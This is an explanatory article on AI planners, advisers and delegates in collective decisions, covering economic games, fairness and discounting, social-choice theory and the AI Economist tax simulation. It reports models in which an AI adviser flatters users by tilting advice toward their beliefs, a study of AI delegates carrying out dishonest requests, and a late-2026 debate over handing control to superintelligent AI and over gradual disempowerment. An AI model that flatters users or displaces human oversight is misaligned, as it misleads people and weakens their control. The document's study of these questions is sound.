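# Can AI be steered toward fair and sustainable outcomes, and can its advice improve collective decisions?

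## Steering, advice and collective decisions explained

A collective decision is one that a group makes together, or that someone makes on its behalf. Examples include how a town charges for water, how a country taxes income, and how many fish a fleet may land. Groups and governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in such decisions, sometimes for advice and sometimes to design the rules. This raises the questions of whether people can steer an AI system toward fair and environmentally sustainable outcomes, and whether groups make better decisions with an AI system's advice than without it.

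Whether AI can be steered toward fair and sustainable outcomes and whether its advice can improve collective decisions are separate questions. People may ignore advice from a system that aims at a fair outcome, or closely follow one that aims at the wrong thing. Some of the difficulty also has little to do with AI. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure*, a 2025 review of AI in this area, points out that large groups struggle to enforce agreements and that their members differ in what they want and own. Climate policy also involves value judgements about who bears which burdens. The review adds that using AI well does not guarantee that a group will overcome these difficulties.

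### Four roles for an AI system

Picture an apartment building whose residents share solar panels and a battery. An AI system could help them in at least four ways.

The AI could be an adviser, which gives information or recommendations while people make the decision. A resident who asks a chatbot whether to vote for a bigger battery is using an adviser. So is a welfare officer whose software gives each claim a risk score, though such software is usually called a decision-support system.

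The AI could be a delegate, which acts for a person within limits that the person sets. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the shared battery, where each tenant's AI draws power for its own household but must not drain the battery for everyone else.

A mediator helps with the discussion. If the residents disagree about what to do with spare power, each can write down a view, and the software drafts a statement that most of them might accept. Participants in a large UK study rated the results of one such system, the Habermas Machine, above those of human mediators, according to *Habermolt* (2026).

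Finally, an AI planner sets the rules or the shares for the whole group. In the building, it would set the price each flat pays for stored power at each hour of the day.

A good result for AI in one of these roles does not show that it will do well in the others. The best evidence for this is *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Every group had access to the same language model in three forms: an adviser, a delegate, and a "coach" that commented on a move the player had already drafted. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had captured about 54% of the available gains. Access to the delegate added roughly 8 percentage points. Access to the adviser added less than 1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, because players edited, overrode or ignored much of what it proposed. Yet 44%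 of the players wanted the adviser for a future game, and only 19% wanted the delegate.

The delegate's gain is uncertain. It is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for testing three forms at once, and the comparison group comes from a different study. The lesson about roles does not require this gain to be firmly established, however. The same model, with the same level of skill, had different effects on a group depending on who made the final decision.

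Results can also differ when AI has the same role. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that groups met a shared target more often when delegates played for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people sought more cheating from a machine when they could get it without asking explicitly. Most research on AI advice has involved one person and one machine, but in a group discussion the result depends on who speaks and who influences whom. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) examines groups in which an AI helps a junior or outnumbered member disagree.

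### The games that researchers use

Much of the evidence comes from games in which people play for real money. The simplest is the public goods game, in which players pay into a fund that the experimenter multiplies and shares out. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used a version with four players and a multiplier of 1.6. Suppose that each player holds 10 coins and that the fund comes back in equal shares. A player who pays in *c* coins then ends the round with

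10 − *c* + (1.6 × everyone's payments) ÷ 4.

If all four pay in everything, the fund holds 40 coins, grows to 64, and each player ends with 16. If one player keeps everything, the fund holds 30 and grows to 48. Everyone receives 12 from it, so the player who paid nothing ends with 22 and the others with 12. If nobody pays, each keeps 10.

Each coin a player contributes produces 1.6 coins for the group but returns only 0.4 to that player. A player who cares only about money therefore does best to contribute nothing, whatever the others do, and four such players end with 10 coins each when they could have had 16. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by holding back but all lose if everyone does. It arises whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players.

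The collective-risk game adds a target and a threat, which makes it a closer match for climate policy. In the version Fernández Domingos and colleagues used, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose what they have left.

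If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units, or 2 per round, and ends with 20. If nobody pays, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, or 4 on average. For a general risk *p*, the average when nobody pays is 40 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 20 only when *p* is below one half. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) has language models play the same game and uses that threshold as its dividing line.

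Unlike in the public goods game, a selfish player here sometimes does best to contribute. A player who expects the other five to pay exactly 100 between them does best to pay the missing 20, since keeping 20 for certain beats keeping 4 on average. If the others are going to pay 120 anyway, the same player does best to pay nothing. A group can therefore fail through greed or because its members guess wrong about one another. In the original experiment, only about half of the groups reached the target even at the 90% risk, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. In the repeat by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 8 of 12 groups did.

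A common-pool resource is a limited shared stock, such as fish or water, that regrows if people do not overuse it. Heavy use today leaves less for tomorrow. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) built a game around such a pool, which holds at most 200 units. Each round, a planner hands out some of the pool to four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. Whatever they return grows before it goes back into the pool. If the pool is emptied, the game ends. Researchers also test AI agents in simulated fisheries that work in a similar way.

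### What "fair" could mean

Suppose the four players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins instead. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. The calculation compares each player with every player, including themselves, and counts each pair in both directions, which makes 16 comparisons. Ten show no difference and six show a difference of 8 coins, so the average difference is 48 ÷ 16 = 3. Dividing this by twice the average holding (2 × 4 = 8) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.375. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues used this split in their experiments and liken it to the inequality of present-day Russia.

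Suppose next that the rich player pays in 5 coins, half of what he has, and the others pay in both of theirs. The fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. Three ways of sharing it have a respectable claim to be fair:

| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each poorer player gets back | Final holdings | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4, 4.4, 4.4, 4.4 | 0.17 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 0.33 |
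| In proportion to the fraction of one's means paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 0.08 |

Koster and colleagues call these rules strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian. The rich player can say that he put in more than anyone else, and the others can answer that they gave all they had. This disagreement cannot be settled by calculation, and a designer who tells an AI planner to "be fair" has not yet specified which row of the table to aim for.

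The rules also change how people behave. Under the last rule, the rich player pays in 5 coins and gets back half of that, so he may well stop paying, which leaves less for everybody. In the redistribution experiments, poorer players under that rule soon learned to pay in more, while the richest did not.

A low Gini coefficient also does not mean that a group is doing well. In the example with an equal start, when one player keeps everything and ends on 22 while the other three end on 12, the Gini coefficient is 0.13. When nobody contributes, all four end on 10 and the coefficient falls to 0, although every player is poorer. A planner whose only goal was a low Gini coefficient would prefer the second outcome.

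### What "sustainable" could mean

The best-known definition of sustainable development comes from the Brundtland Report of 1987, written for a United Nations commission. According to the Swiss Federal Office for Spatial Development, the report called development sustainable if it meets people's needs today without making later generations less able to meet theirs. The definition has no end date, so anyone scoring a policy, or training a system to choose one, has to set a time horizon and decide how much each future year counts.

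Governments already discount future benefits. HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) sets out the rates UK officials used at the time to shrink future benefits to a present value: 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that, with nothing counted beyond year 125. The 3.5% combined half a percentage point for impatience, one point for the risk of catastrophe, and two points for the expectation that people in the future will be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them.

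At those rates, £1,000 of benefit in 100 years' time is worth about £51 today. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended a lower schedule of 3%, 2.5% and 2.25%, which would raise that to about £78. The government has since cut its headline rate to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported. A flood defence that failed at the old rate could pass at the new one. Freeman and Groom also advise officials to show the undiscounted figures for projects that span generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An AI system that reports only a single score would leave those figures out.

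The same problem occurs in small games. The common-pool experiment counted a game as sustained if it lasted to round 40. When the planner shared out the pool in proportion to what players had returned, 60% of games lasted that long, but none of them still had all four players. These games would not count as sustained if the measure also required every player to remain.

### Two kinds of AI system

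Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Its developers choose the reward, which for an AI planner is often a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's outcomes into one score.

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots run on language models, as do many of the newer AI advisers, delegates and mediators.

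The disputes about fairness and time horizons arise when designers choose what to reward a planner for. In their 2022 work, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues rewarded the planner for winning players' votes. For the common-pool game, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues rewarded it for the total that players took home over the whole game. In both cases the planner practised on virtual players, neural networks that imitate the choices of earlier human players, because practising on live people would have been too expensive and slow.

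### The evidence and its weak points

Theory shows what follows from a set of assumptions, so its conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Simulation can run through thousands of games or decades of policy in a short time, but it doesn't observe real people. The Stockholm Resilience Centre researchers warn that simulated citizens built on language models carry over biases from the training text and can portray marginalised groups simplistically. They also note that simulations with reinforcement learning take a lot of computing power and are hard to interpret.

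Experiments with paid participants show how real people behave when real money is at stake, and random assignment lets researchers separate cause from coincidence. But the games are short and artificial, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether their pattern holds outside one bargaining game. Samples can also be small. One arm of the delegation experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues had eight groups, so each group accounted for 12.5 percentage points of the arm's success rate. Who runs the experiments also matters. Google DeepMind staff worked on both planner studies and the bargaining study, and the company helped fund *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), the report that contains the Stockholm chapter.

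Deliberation trials and surveys record what people think of a process or its result, but liking something is different from benefiting from it, as the bargainers who preferred the adviser showed. Tests of chatbots put policy questions to a model and score the answers. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they measure what the model writes, not what a minister or voter does with it, and their results go out of date when the model changes.

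Field trials give the most direct evidence on whether advice helps, because they compare real decisions made with and without a system. They are slow and hard to arrange, and a result from one agency may depend heavily on its staff and local law. Audits and inquiries examine systems already in use and can uncover harms that no laboratory game would produce. They often begin after something has gone wrong, so they over-represent failures, and they can rarely show how the same cases would have turned out without the software.

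## The theoretical case for and against AI in collective choice

The case for using AI in collective choice starts from human limitations. Officials compare only a handful of policies, read a fraction of the evidence and look a few years ahead, and parties to a dispute miss deals that would suit all of them. An AI system that eased these limitations could help a group choose better. Critics accept much of this argument. Their main objections concern whose values the system should serve, whether it can obtain the knowledge it needs, and what gives anyone the right to decide for others.

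### What AI could add

A town's water tariff might have ten settings, such as the fixed fee, the price per litre in a drought and the discount for large families. If each setting has five possible levels, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, possible tariffs. A council might compare four of them, while an AI planner with a simulation of the town can score far more. If the best tariff is probably not among the council's four, and the simulation ranks tariffs roughly correctly, the wider search should find a better one.

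The premise about the simulation is the weak one. Every score contains some error, and the more candidates a search covers, the more likely it is that the winner came first because of a lucky error. Suppose all the tariffs are equally good, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the top scorer out of 10 will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the top scorer out of 9.8 million more than 5. A wide search is still useful when the real differences between policies are large compared with the errors, but the council should trust the winning score less than the scores of the tariffs it picked by hand.

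AI can also process more evidence and public input than any staff could read. Galaz and colleagues drew on an AI-supported overview of more than 8,500 academic publications for their report on sustainability research, and concluded that AI can improve decisions and clarify complex environmental problems. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. The agents would vote on every law, which citizens don't have time to do, and this would make direct democracy practical again.

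Lavi's proposal works only if the agent can accurately predict how its citizen would vote. Many people have no opinion on a water tariff until they have heard the arguments, so the agent would have to invent one for them. Volume is also a problem, because lobby groups can generate comments by the million with the same software that ministries could use to read them.

A third argument is that AI could help voters take the long term into account. Politicians face voters every few years, and officials discount distant benefits. An AI system could model a sea wall's effects over a century and show voters the results. This should help if voters neglect the future because they cannot picture it. But a voter who understands the forecast and still prefers lower taxes today has made a value judgement that a better forecast would not correct.

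The designer then has to choose whether the system should mirror the preferences people express or exercise judgement about what serves their interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) calls the first kind of system a delegate and the second a trustee, terms borrowed from theories of political representation. A delegate reintroduces the voters' short-sightedness, but with a trustee the designer has to justify putting the system's view of a person's interests above the person's own.

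The argument about agreements is perhaps the strongest of the four, because it does not require the AI to know what is good for anyone. Two towns on a river might disagree about how to divide the water and who pays for a flood wall. Getting its way on water is worth 8 to the upper town and 3 to the lower one, while getting its way on the wall is worth 2 to the upper town and 7 to the lower one. If they split both issues evenly, each town gets 5. If the upper town wins on water and the lower town wins on the wall, they get 8 and 7. Negotiators who settle one issue at a time can easily miss such a trade, and with a dozen issues there are more possible packages than people can check.

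To find the trade, though, the mediator must learn what each side cares about, and each side gains by exaggerating. If the upper town claims that the wall matters to it as well, it may get a concession on the wall too. Hearing both sides in confidence reduces this problem but does not remove it. The deal may also be bad for a third town downstream that took no part in the negotiation.

### Arrow's theorem

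When three or more options are available, a group needs some rule that turns its members' rankings into a decision. Majority voting is the obvious candidate. Let three residents of the building with the solar panels choose what to do with their spare power:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sell it | Store it | Share it |
| Ben | Store it | Share it | Sell it |
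| Cara | Share it | Sell it | Store it |

Ana and Cara prefer selling to storing, so selling beats storing by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer storing to sharing, so storing beats sharing. But Ben and Cara prefer sharing to selling, so sharing beats selling. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each resident's own ranking is consistent.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If the residents first vote between selling and storing, selling wins and then loses to sharing. If they first vote between storing and sharing, storing wins and then loses to selling. An AI system that only drew up the agenda would decide the outcome here.

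The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. In the form of the theorem now standard, a rule takes the rankings of two or more people over at least three options and produces a ranking for the group. Arrow's conditions are:

- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- **Consistency.** The result is a complete ranking without circles. If the group puts selling above storing and storing above sharing, it puts selling above sharing.
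- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence.** The group's ordering of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no single person whose preferences the group always follows.

No rule meets all five. Majority voting fails on consistency, as the residents found. Giving 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third always yields a consistent ranking, but it fails on independence. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two voters switch to B, A, C, then A beats B by 8 points to 7, even though no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

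Arrow's theorem is an argument against the idea that a powerful enough AI could simply compute what a group wants, because any rule has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. With more computing power, an AI can apply a rule faster or find one that fails less often in practice, but it cannot find a rule that Arrow proved impossible. Someone must therefore make a value judgment about which condition to give up.

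One way out is to consider how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. Arrow's rules do not use this information, but an AI system might estimate it from interviews and electricity meters. Suppose it estimates that selling is worth 10, 3 and 5 to Ana, Ben and Cara respectively, storing is worth 9, 10 and 1, and sharing is worth 4, 6 and 7. These scores fit the rankings in the table, and adding them up breaks the circle because storing has the highest total, at 20.

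But sharing is best for whoever does worst, since its lowest score is 4, compared with 3 for selling and 1 for storing. The residents must still choose between the highest total and the highest minimum. They must also accept that one point for Ana means as much as one point for Cara, which they can't establish with a meter. The extra information is useful, but the residents now make the value choice when they pick a social welfare function to combine the scores, rather than when they pick a voting rule.

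Cycles also do not arise in every dispute. If the options lie along a line, such as a low, medium or high tariff, everyone prefers options closer to their favourite, and the number of voters is odd, majority voting gives a consistent ranking and the middle voter's favourite wins. In such cases Arrow's theorem is no obstacle to asking an AI system what the majority prefers. The theorem applies to human committees as much as to computers, so it is no reason to prefer a committee. It counts only against the claim that AI removes the need to choose among values.

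### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning applies even when everyone agrees on the goal. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that a good allocation depends heavily on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which vessel is leaving half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat is about to become vacant. This knowledge is spread across millions of people, and much of it is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to write it down. A planner can use only the knowledge they receive, so Hayek concluded that people acting on their own knowledge, guided by prices, will usually do better than a planner.

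His example was tin. If a mine closes or a new use for tin appears, the price rises and users economise without needing to know which of the two happened.

Oskar Lange, an economist on the other side of the debate, replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that the market was a kind of pre-electronic calculating device and that computers could take over much of its work. AI makes this reply stronger. Sensors and payment records now capture facts that nobody used to write down, and language models can read the reports, complaints and messages in which people describe local conditions. For example, software that reads every meter in the apartment building each second has more information about the building's electricity use than any resident does.

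However, the meters record only past behaviour under past conditions. They do not show that Cara would gladly run her washing machine at night to save two euros. She may not know this herself until she sees the price, so the knowledge may not exist yet for a planner to collect. Asking her brings back the problem of the two towns, because residents will overstate their need if that gets them more power.

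Language models have a related limit. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise relations among people. On this account, a person who uses a language model is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote the text it learned from. If so, the model can pass on much of what people have written, but far less of what they know and have never put into words.

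Hayek's argument is therefore strong against an AI that allocates everything in an economy, but weak against one that runs a battery or sets a price and lets people respond as they like. The argument also limits what experiments with AI planners can show. In the redistribution game, every fact that matters is in the rules and the coins, so the planner can observe what it needs. Its success there shows little about settings where the important facts are in people's heads.

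### The right to decide

Suppose that an AI system did know enough, and that its decisions were better than an elected council's. It might still have no right to make them. David Estlund, a philosopher, developed this objection against rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He breaks the case for expert rule into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how people reached them.
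2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. Their superior knowledge gives them the right to rule.

Estlund accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. A doctor may know what a stranger ought to eat but has no right to decide it for them. As Estlund puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Laws bind everybody, so he thinks their justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. The same argument applies if an AI system takes the experts' place.

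Public support for replacing politicians with AI does not show that AI would have a right to rule, because people have put up with many rulers who had no such right. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans, 31% of Britons and more than 75% of Chinese respondents. Researchers can also measure losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as legitimate, but this does not establish a right to rule either.

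A better answer to Estlund's objection is that democracies already hand decisions to experts. Parliaments let independent central banks set interest rates, and could give an AI planner a similar mandate. The planner's authority would then come from the voters, who could take it back. Estlund's view is compatible with this, since he holds that democracy's authority comes partly from its tendency to decide better than chance. His objection rules out an AI that governs because it is clever, but not advisory AI or a limited power that an elected body grants and can revoke.

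John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), about rule by algorithm, gives a reason to doubt that a formal mandate is enough. Danaher argues that a legitimate public procedure must let people take part and understand how it works, and that algorithms increasingly work in ways people cannot follow. For example, if welfare software wrongly flags a claimant for fraud and nobody can say why, the claimant cannot contest the reason. Danaher considers both resisting such systems and adapting to them, and thinks neither is likely to succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

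It is also hard to see how ministers and juries reach their decisions, so opacity alone is not enough reason to reject AI. But journalists can question a minister, and voters can remove her without understanding how she thinks. An AI planner would need a similar check, such as a right of appeal to a person who can overrule it.

### Who sets the objective

The redistribution game with one rich player and three poorer ones shows how much depends on a planner's reward. All three sharing rules hand out the same number of coins, so maximising that round's total gives no basis for choosing between them. A term in the reward for inequality or contributions does provide a basis, and so affects how much the rich player ends up with. If the players can neither see nor change that term, whoever wrote it has power over them that they never granted.

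Someone sets the objective in any system, with or without AI. The Treasury's discount rates, for example, influenced which flood defences the UK built. Because the Treasury published its rates, outside economists could criticise them, and the government later cut the main one. A published reward function would allow the same scrutiny, and would probably be easier to check than a minister's motives. The researchers could also give the players a say, as Koster and colleagues did when they rewarded their planner for winning votes, although the researchers still chose majority support as the goal.

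This reply works less well for language models, because nobody can read their objective off a formula. Few people control these models, too. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, points to a US government order that restricted access to some models made by the AI company Anthropic, which showed Europeans that a foreign government could cut off their access with a single order. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation. Her article is an opinion piece, but the concentration of control she describes can exist even if the executives have good intentions.

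### Advice that people want to hear

All of this assumes that the people who receive advice want it to be accurate, but leaders may not. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) gives one reason, using a model of a ruler choosing an adviser. In the model, competent advisers are more dangerous to the ruler because they are better at judging which plot against him would succeed, so insecure rulers choose loyal but less competent advisers.

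*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a newer paper by the same economists, describes how an AI's advice can be distorted even though software cannot seize power and the person it advises is not a ruler. That person is an ordinary individual with political preferences and some prior beliefs. The AI has better information about a fact that matters to the person's choice, such as whether a carbon tax would cut emissions. Its objective combines the accuracy of its advice with how well off the person feels, which gives it an incentive to tilt its messages toward what the person would like to believe.

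A sophisticated user expects the tilt and corrects for it but, according to Egorov and Sonin, still learns less than they would from an honest adviser, because the messages also become less responsive to the facts. A naive user underestimates the incentive and mistakes flattery for information. In the model, when many naive users with different politics do this, their factual beliefs move apart, leading to polarisation and radicalisation.

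The theory also implies that people who are already well informed receive more informative and less biased advice, so those who most need help get the worst advice. Greater sophistication helps users interpret messages but can make the messages themselves worse. The distortion matters most when a person's preferences and beliefs conflict. Someone who dislikes the carbon tax but suspects that it works can be talked out of a correct belief, while advice has little effect on someone who dislikes the tax and is already sure it will fail.

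A simpler model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more hopeful. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Two users start with opposite beliefs, a distance *G* apart, and the AI receives a noisy signal of the truth. If it adds a tilt *b* toward each user's side, and the users expect a tilt *e*, then the distance between their choices after the advice is

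(1 − *w*) × *G* + 2*w* × (*b* − *e*),

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the users give to the advice. The 2 appears because the tilt pushes one user up and the other down.

With *G* = 8 and *w* = 0.5, users who correctly expect the tilt end up 4 apart. The shared signal halves their disagreement, and the sycophancy does no harm. If the tilt is 2 and they expect none, they end up 6 apart, so they still converge, but by less. Advice drives them further apart than they began only if the unexpected part of the tilt is more than *G* ÷ 2, which is 4 here.

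The two models give different results for sophisticated users because the tilt works differently in each. If the tilt is a fixed amount, a user who knows the amount can subtract it and lose nothing. If the AI also mutes its response to bad news, subtraction cannot recover the missing information. To find out which model is closer to the truth, Egorov and Sonin propose varying a user's stated preferences and beliefs independently and inferring from the replies how much the advice responds to the facts.

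Neither model includes a leader. A minister would fit the pattern if their AI had learned to please its user, and a minister who can choose between systems may well choose the more agreeable one. But ministers have rivals and civil servants who bring them unwelcome facts, so the result may not fully apply to them.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about some of these questions. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and in many cases should. According to Mills, supporters of this view argue that once an AI system is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing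 disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They give self-driving cars as a parallel.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by standards derived from human values. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

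Executives at rival companies took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

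Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. This is close to Estlund's position. Amodei opposes AI governing society but often favours using it for tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed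 that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The named executives all rejected handing government over to AI. They also had commercial reasons to say so, since they compete for the same customers and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear at the extremes, but much public administration lies in between. For example, software that ranks benefit claims for investigation completes a task but also helps decide whom the state pursues.

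Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the AI industry's real attitude toward machines taking over institutions is resignation. In an October lecture, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in AI consider the takeover inevitable, whether or not they think it good. Ball disagrees, and argues that people who hold this view have overestimated how fast AI displaces humans. He conceded that he might be wrong if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people. The published version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

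Opposing a handover of control to AI is easier than preventing one. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that the AI companies have no worked-out alternative, and that the only better one he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. People could also lose control without anyone choosing to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government, it can weaken the means by which people control those systems, including voting and consumer choice. For example, a parliament might keep the legal power to revoke an AI planner's mandate but, after some years, have no staff who still know how to do the planner's job.

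## AI planners in simulated economies and climate negotiations

The case for an AI planner depends on a simulation that ranks policies roughly correctly. Researchers have built such simulations for income tax, where one government sets the rules, and for climate policy, where no single government can set them for every country. In both, the simulated people or countries also learn, so a policy that scores well early in training can fail once they have adapted to it.

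### How the AI Economist works

The best-known AI planner for taxes is the AI Economist, built mainly by researchers at the software company Salesforce. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used it in a small simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build.

In the basic version, four workers move around a grid of 25 by 25 squares. They pick up wood and stone, which they can sell to one another for up to 10 coins a unit. One unit of each makes a house, which earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes labour, with 0.21 units for a step, 0.05 for a trade and 2.1 for building a house. The most skilled worker learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell, although the researchers wrote no rule about specialising.

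A game lasts ten tax years of 100 moves each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, which allows 1.8 billion different schedules. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and shares it out equally. The planner sees everyone's trades, income and holdings but not their skill, much like a real tax office.

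Both the workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning. Each worker tries to maximise its utility,

*u* = (*C*^0.77 − 1) ÷ 0.77 − *L*,

where *C* is the worker's coins and *L* is the labour it has done so far. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra coin adds less than the one before. Suppose a worker has 100 coins and the materials for a house worth 10. Without tax, the 10 coins add about 3.4 to utility and the labour takes away 2.1, so building pays. At a tax rate of 60%, the worker keeps 4 coins and gets back another 1.5 as a quarter of the tax. Those 5.5 coins add only 1.9, so the worker does better not to build.

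Training the planner and the workers at the same time is unstable, because each change in tax rates alters which actions benefit the workers, and each change in their behaviour makes the planner's experience out of date. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained them in stages. The workers first practised for tens of millions of moves without taxes. Labour costs rose gradually during this stage, because beginners who face the full cost of every wasted move tend to learn to do nothing.

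The second stage introduced taxes and lasted a billion moves. The maximum rate started at 10% and then rose. At first the planner set rates largely at random, so the workers learned to respond to many different tax schedules before the planner began to optimise them.

### What the planner tries to maximise

Zheng and colleagues tried two objectives. The first multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that equality is 0 when one worker has everything.

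Suppose that four workers earn 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins without tax. A flat tax of 50%, shared out equally, makes everyone earn 20% less, and a tax of 90% makes everyone earn 60% less:

| Flat tax | Final holdings | Total coins | Equality | Equality × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10, 20, 30, 100 | 160 | 0.42 | 67 |
| 50% | 20, 24, 28, 56 | 128 | 0.71 | 91 |
| 90% | 14.8, 15.2, 15.6, 18.4 | 64 | 0.94 | 60 |

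The middle tax works best because the gain in equality outweighs the lost output. At 90%, the workers are nearly equal but there is too little to share.

This objective puts more weight on fairness than its name suggests. For four workers, the product equals a weighted sum of their coins, with weights of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 from poorest to richest, so a coin that stays with the richest worker adds nothing to the score.

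The second objective adds up the workers' utilities, weighting each by the inverse of the worker's income, so a worker with 20 coins counts five times as much as one with 100. Zheng and colleagues call this utilitarian, although a classical utilitarian would weight everyone equally.

### Results against the Saez formula

The main benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate at a particular income as

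rate = (1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*).

Here *G* is the weight society puts on an extra coin for people above that income, and *a* is larger when fewer people earn far more than that. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep rises by 1%. If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 31%, and one of 3 gives 12%.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in an economy where the formula is known to be right. Each of 100 workers chose once how much to work, and no worker's choice affected the others. The planner arrived at almost the same tax rates and welfare as the formula without using any economic theory, which is good evidence that the training method works.

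In the grid world with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on utilitarian welfare. With ten workers on a larger map, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. Its four-worker tax schedule was unusual in setting the highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins.

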